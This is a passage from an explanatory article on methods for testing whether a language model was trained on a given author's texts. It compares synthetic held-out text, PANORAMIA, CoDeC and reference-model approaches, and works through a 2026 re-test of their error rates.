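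The method may also work less well for an obscure writer than it did in the experiments. Llama 3 had probably already trained on many Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and StackExchange posts, which would help it imitate them. Imitating a little-known novelist would depend much more on the fine-tuning.

The tester trains the generator on the author's passages, so its endings depend on the suspect set even if it had never encountered the author before. This training gives the endings the right names, subjects and style, but it also means they are not fully unseen. After 100 passes through the author's text, the generator is likely to have memorised phrases and perhaps whole sentences, which it can repeat in its endings.

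Exchangeability fails for the simpler reason that the author's ending is always the real one, and no random draw could have made it the generated one. The p-value therefore can't come from the chance of such a draw. It is evidence about whether one classifier does better than another, and the tester needs a further argument to attribute the difference to training.

The publication effect is another possible reason, because readers quote the author's real sentences but never the generated ones. A classifier that uses only the words can't correct for this. The experiments hardly tested the problem because the effect was small for the Pile and absent for the blog posts.

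Zhao and colleagues hope that lawyers will use the method during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. A p-value well below 0.01 could reasonably support a demand for the developer's training records. It would be much weaker as the only evidence at a trial, especially for a famous book.

### Adding a language model to the baseline

*PANORAMIA* (Kazmi, Lautraite and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of comparing two classifiers to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. The auditor already knows that the model trained on certain texts and wants to know how strongly they influenced it. A generator trained on some of these texts produces the non-members. The auditor then compares a baseline classifier, which does not use the target model, with one that also uses the target model's loss.

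Kazmi and colleagues express the result on the scale of differential privacy, a formal limit on how much one training example can affect a model. If the limit is $\varepsilon$, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. They measure the generator's imperfection on the same scale with a number $c$, defined by

$$P_G(x) \ge e^{-c}\,P_D(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

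where $P_D$ is the distribution of the real texts and $P_G$ that of the generated ones. A perfect generator has $c = 0$. The baseline classifier gives a lower bound on $c$, and the classifier that uses the target's loss gives a lower bound on $c + \varepsilon$. The difference between the two bounds is the estimate of $\varepsilon$.

For text, the researchers fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles and used another GPT-2 to generate synthetic ones. The last column shows their results when they replaced the generated articles with real unseen ones.

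| Passes through the training data | Bound on $c$ | Bound on $c+\varepsilon$ | Estimate of $\varepsilon$ | Estimate with real unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 3.62 | 3.85 | 0.22 | 1.04 |
| 75 | 3.62 | 5.20 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| 150 | 3.62 | 6.02 | 2.40 | 3.60 |

The estimates rise with the number of passes, as they should. They are always lower than those from real text, so generated text understated the effect of training in this experiment. Even at 37 passes, far more than the usual one, the estimate of 0.22 was smaller than its margin of error.

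Kazmi and colleagues do not claim that the estimate is a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. The baseline shows only that the generator is at least a certain distance from perfect. If a better baseline would have found a larger $c$, part of the effect attributed to training comes from flaws in the generated text. Likewise, the AUC of 53.8% for the blogger shows only that real and generated endings differ by at least that much.

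PANORAMIA has a partial remedy that Zhao and colleagues did not adopt. It trains a helper model on generated data and gives the helper's loss to the baseline classifier, so the baseline can also use a model's loss to recognise generated examples. In one image experiment, the helper raised the bound on $c$ by as much as 1.19. Without it, the researchers could have overestimated the effect of training by that much, a large error given that their whole estimate for one image model was 0.67.

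A claimant could adapt this by giving the text-only classifier the membership scores of a control model that can't have trained on the author's work. The target's scores would then have to add information that the control's scores lack. If the control is about as capable as the target, this would remove much of the effect of differences between human and machine writing. As with drafts, an ordinary control would not remove the publication effect.

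A claimant can also check for false positives by running the whole test on several older models that developers finished before the author published anything. If the test detects training in any of them more often than the threshold allows, the generated text is not good enough, which is a clear reason to stop. Passing this check doesn't prove that the text is good enough for a newer and more capable target.

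### Giving both sides the same flaws

Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, try a different remedy for images. They estimate what share of a collection a developer used to train an image generator. They use Stable Diffusion to make a new version of each image with similar content, which serves as a non-member. Generated images have faint patterns in their fine detail that photographs lack, so they also pass the real images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses an image and reconstructs it. The reconstructions show the same scenes but have patterns similar to those in the generated images.

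The results do not show that the autoencoder helps. Łapacz and colleagues tested five target models with four ways of estimating the share, and report that the autoencoder corrected most of the bias on four of the models. But in their table of average errors, it reduced the error in only 4 of the 20 combinations of model and method. Most of the changes were small, but the average error for the one diffusion model they tested rose from about 0.18 to 0.25. The estimates also depended on how much noise the researchers added before generating each new version. On two of the models, lowering the noise setting from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the average error from 0.109 to 0.220.

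The developer had used some text from every collection tested, so the experiment can't measure how often the method would give a false positive when the developer had used none.

The researchers in the study deliberately used a generator of a different type from the target. For example, they used a diffusion model to test an autoregressive one, which builds an image piece by piece. When they used the same type for both, the method greatly underestimated the share of training images. A model tends to give low losses to the output of similar models, so the generated images looked like training data. The same problem could affect text, because Llama 3 and the models that authors want to test are all autoregressive and predict one token at a time. A diffusion language model might make a better generator, but Zhao and colleagues did not try one.

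Text has no obvious equivalent of the autoencoder. The target model may still recognise a photograph after every pixel has changed slightly, but words can't be changed in such small steps. A program that reconstructs a sentence exactly adds no machine-like patterns, and if it changes the words, the result is no longer the text that the developer may have copied. For example, translating the real endings into French and back would make them more like machine writing but would also remove much of the trace of training. The tester can make spacing and punctuation uniform across the real and synthetic endings, but that removes only superficial differences.

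The closest equivalent is to have a machine rewrite the text before publication, as STAMP does, so that the public and private versions both have the machine's patterns. It is too late to do this for work already in print.

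## A 2026 re-test on 25 models

In most of the experiments in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, the generator had far more text than one author is likely to have. In June 2026, Zarzecki and colleagues tried the method with much less text. They compared it with dataset inference on real held-out text and with a third method, CoDeC, which needs no held-out text. They ran 335 evaluations on 25 models for which they knew the right answers, and 201 were correct.

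*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) proposed CoDeC, which checks whether a model predicts each text in a collection better or worse when another text from the same collection comes first. The added text usually helps if the collection is unfamiliar but can interfere if the model has memorised it, so the score is the percentage of texts that the model predicts worse. Zarzecki and colleagues treated a score above 80% as a sign that the model was trained on the collection and a score below 60% as a sign that it was not. They did not count scores in between as correct.

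The table adds up the correct results in the paper. Its last row shows how well a tester would have done by always answering "not trained".

| Method | Pythia, Pile text | OLMo 2, benchmarks | Medical models | Polish models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real held-out text | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 | 18 of 28 | 47 of 66 | 105 of 144 |
| Synthetic held-out text | 12 of 32 | 13 of 15 | not tried | not tried | 25 of 47 |
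| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 | 11 of 28 | 35 of 66 | 71 of 144 |
| Always "not trained" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 | 14 of 28 | 51 of 66 | 96 of 144 |

Always answering "not trained" would have easily beaten CoDeC. In the 47 cases where the researchers tried synthetic text, it would have been right in 28, while the test was right in 25. The test with real held-out text did only slightly better than always answering "not trained". The totals are therefore a poor measure of how useful a method is to a claimant, who needs to know which errors were misses and which were false accusations.

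### Four sources with 2,000 texts each

The first task is the closest to an author's situation. The researchers took 2,000 texts per set from four parts of the Pile: general web pages, European Parliament proceedings, Hacker News discussions and StackExchange posts. A novel contains about that many short passages. They tested Pythia models of four sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on text from inside and outside the training data.

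With real held-out text, all four errors were misses. The test failed to detect training on the web pages at any model size, with p-values between 0.95 and 1.00. According to the paper's discussion, the test worked at every size, but its table shows these misses. Maini and colleagues had detected training on the same source with a larger Pythia model, and it is unclear why the smaller ones gave such different results. None of the 16 tests on unseen text produced a false accusation. However, the held-out text was still the Pile's own random draw.

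The test did much worse with synthetic text. It missed the training in all 16 cases where training had occurred, and its only four positive results were false. These were on Hacker News discussions the models had not seen, one for each model size, with p-values from 0.006 to 0.049.

CoDeC gave a score above 80% in all 32 cases, so half of its results wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on the text. For the web pages, it scored 86% to 88% on text from the training data and 84% to 86% on unseen text. For the parliamentary proceedings, the unseen text scored slightly higher than the text from the training data.

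These are errors only if CoDeC is supposed to identify the exact texts used in training. Zawalski and colleagues state that a high score does not prove a model trained on those exact texts, and they deliberately count training on closely related text as contamination. When they fine-tuned a model on some questions from the MMLU benchmark, the score also became high for MMLU questions the model had not trained on. Their headline result, an AUC of 99.9%, comes from distinguishing collections in the training data from different collections published later, which is a much easier task. If an author published half of their posts and a model trained on them, CoDeC would probably give the withheld half a high score too.

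A low score does not rule out training on the data either. All three OLMo 2 models in the next task had trained on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, but the smallest scored 86%, the middle one 56% and the largest 17%.

### Benchmark splits as held-out text

Most benchmarks have a train split that developers may use and a test split for evaluation. The test split seems suitable as held-out text because it has the same format and subject as the train split, and usually the same creators. Zarzecki and colleagues used it this way with OLMo 2. OLMo 2's developer had trained the models on GSM8K's train split but not, according to the paper, on the train splits of MMLU or DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark.

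The test reported that models of all three sizes had been trained on all three train splits. The three findings on GSM8K were correct, but the six on MMLU and DROP appear to be false accusations. The researchers suggest that the test detected differences in difficulty, style or construction between a benchmark's two splits, though they did not establish this for MMLU and DROP. Popular benchmarks also circulate in many copies, so some of the six findings could be correct if a copy entered the training data unnoticed. The correct findings on GSM8K are weak evidence that the test works, because it gave the same answer for every benchmark.

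The Polish models are a clearer case. The test indicated that all 11 had trained on a dataset of alignment data, which developers use to adjust a finished model's answers, but only three had. Since the result was the same whether or not a model had used the data, it probably came from a difference between the two splits.

The test also missed real training in 10 of 14 cases for the medical models, including every case involving one set of exam questions, and in 11 of 15 cases for the Polish models. Some of the Polish sets had only about 1,150 examples per side.

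The most important cases for a claimant are those where the suspicion is wrong. The paper's tables include 24 tests of a train split that the model had not trained on, and 14 of them (58%) wrongly indicated training. The tests cover only a few datasets and closely related models, so they are not independent and 58% is not a general error rate. They do show that false positives can be common when the held-out text looks suitable but isn't.

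An author who offers a different book as held-out text is in a worse position, because two books usually differ much more than two splits of a benchmark. A novelist's published novel and a later, unpublished one have different characters, settings and plots, and probably different editors. Clustering adds to the problem because there is only one book on each side. Cutting each book into thousands of passages does not show how much the author's books normally differ from one another. A permutation test that treats the book as the unit has only two ways to assign the labels, so its p-value can't be below 0.5.

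Comparing several models on the same pair of texts is more informative. Zarzecki and colleagues also tested models from Google, Alibaba and Meta whose training data is not fully public. Dataset inference detected training on GSM8K in every family except Google's Gemma 3, and they infer that Google probably did not train Gemma 3 on it. A difference between the splits is the same for every model, so it can't easily explain why one family stands out, though it could affect some models more than others. As with synthetic text, a novelist could check the second novel by running the test on models released before the first novel came out.

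### Why synthetic text failed

Zarzecki and colleagues traced the failure on the Pile to the quality of the generated endings. The text-only classifier could already recognise most of them, and the membership scores added little. For the parliamentary proceedings, the p-values were close to 1 whether or not the models had trained on the text. Zhao and colleagues had seen the same result when they used paraphrases by GPT-4 Turbo.

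The Hacker News results are more worrying because the scores did help, but mainly with text the model had not seen. They raised the classifier's AUC from 90% to 93% for unseen discussions and only to about 91% for discussions in the training data. The scores must have reflected differences between human and machine writing that the text-only classifier had missed. Poor synthetic text can therefore lead to a false accusation as well as a failure to detect training.

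To check whether a shortage of text was the cause, the researchers repeated the second half of the test with the endings that Zhao and colleagues had released. The generator that wrote those endings had been trained on nearly all the available text from each source. The table compares the two runs with the original results for the same sources and model sizes.

| Source | Text-only AUC, 2,000 texts | Correct | Text-only AUC, released endings | Correct | Correct in the original study |
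|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 88% | 4 of 8 | 51–55% | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| European Parliament | 89–90% | 4 of 8 | 51% | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Hacker News | 90% | 0 of 8 | 53–57% | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| StackExchange | 79–83% | 4 of 8 | 52–54% | 4 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

With better synthetic text, the number of correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32, and the false positives disappeared. But the test still missed nine cases of training that the original study had detected with the same generated endings, so the quality of the endings can't explain these misses.

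### Was the re-test fair?

The re-test differed from the original method in several ways, including the length of the passages. Its generated endings alone were 128 tokens long, while whole passages in the original had at most 64 tokens and the parliamentary ones only 32. In a longer ending, the generator has more chances to make mistakes and the classifier has more words to use as evidence. Zhao and colleagues advise choosing the passage length that gives the lowest text-only AUC, so a tester who followed this advice would have tried shorter passages after seeing an AUC of 90%.

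The original also took more passages from each document, up to 30 from each of 3,000 web pages and up to 200 from each of 290 parliamentary documents. The released endings were therefore shorter and came from a better-trained generator. Because the rerun changed both the length and the generator's training at once, it does not show how much of the failure came from having only 2,000 texts. An author with a few long books might do better than the first run suggests by cutting them into short passages.

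The remaining misses probably come from the calibration. The re-test used four membership scores, while ordinary dataset inference uses 52. For StackExchange posts in the smallest model's training data, the scores raised the AUC by 1.4 percentage points in the re-test and by 7.8 in the original. Zhao and colleagues also adjusted outlier removal to the size of the model, whereas Zarzecki and colleagues kept the default settings. The re-test's linear classifier for combining scores differs less from the original, which uses a linear layer with only positive weights.

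The re-test also replaced the original's paired comparison with an unpaired t-test. If paired values have a correlation of 0.9, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 3.2 times as large and raises a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.16. The change of test may have had a similar effect on the largest model's results. On StackExchange posts from that model's training data, the scores raised the AUC by 3.4 points in the re-test (p = 0.12) and 3.0 points in the original (p = 0.002).

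Zarzecki and colleagues used a p-value threshold of 0.1 instead of the original 0.05, which makes both detections and false positives more likely. This didn't change the results of their two runs on the Pile, where no p-value fell between the two thresholds. It did change the results for OLMo 2, where the synthetic version's only correct detection, for the 13-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, had a p-value of 0.06.

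The re-test is therefore good evidence of how the method performs on a small collection with default settings, but weaker evidence against the method as published. Running Zhao and colleagues' own code on 2,000 short passages per source, with the settings fixed in advance, would largely settle the question.

Nobody appears to have done this, and Zhao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. The two groups are connected through Dubiński, who worked with two of Zhao's co-authors on the image method of Łapacz and colleagues.

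### Reference models instead of held-out text

Another approach compares models instead of texts. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, start with five open models that have not trained on the suspect set and fine-tune a copy of each on it. They then check whether the target model's answers are more like the originals' or the fine-tuned copies'. The method needs only the target's written answers, so it also works on models whose companies do not reveal token probabilities.

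The suspect set must consist of questions or instructions with answers. The tester first selects the items on which fine-tuning moved every reference model's answer much closer to the one in the dataset, then gives the target each item three times. If the target resembles the fine-tuned copies on more than half of these items, the tester concludes that it was trained on the dataset.

Zhou and colleagues ran 160 tests on four instruction datasets, half with models that had trained on the dataset and half with models that had not, and made no errors. In a harder experiment, they split each dataset in two and checked whether models trained on one half would seem to have trained on the other. This produced five false positives in 100 tests. Adding more reference models corrected three of them but reduced the number of usable items, often to fewer than 50, so that a few chance results could reverse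 the conclusion. When models had trained on only three-quarters of a dataset, the method missed two of 40, and it missed more when they had trained on half.

Preparing the reference models took 4 to 18 hours on a machine with one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and testing a target took less than half an hour. At a rental price of $2 an hour, for example, the longest preparation would cost $36, which one author could afford. The cost is low because the reference models already exist and only need fine-tuning. Łapacz and colleagues estimate that training a single comparable model from scratch, for an image generator with 1.5 billion parameters, takes more than 1,500 hours on the same kind of processor.

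The greater obstacle is that nobody appears to have tried the method on a book. An author would have to turn the text into prompts and answers, such as by asking for the continuation of a passage. The models in the experiments were also fine-tuned on the datasets, usually over several passes, which leaves a much stronger trace than pretraining. The publication effect also remains, because the original reference models may have been trained on fewer reviews and quotations of the book than a newer target model was.
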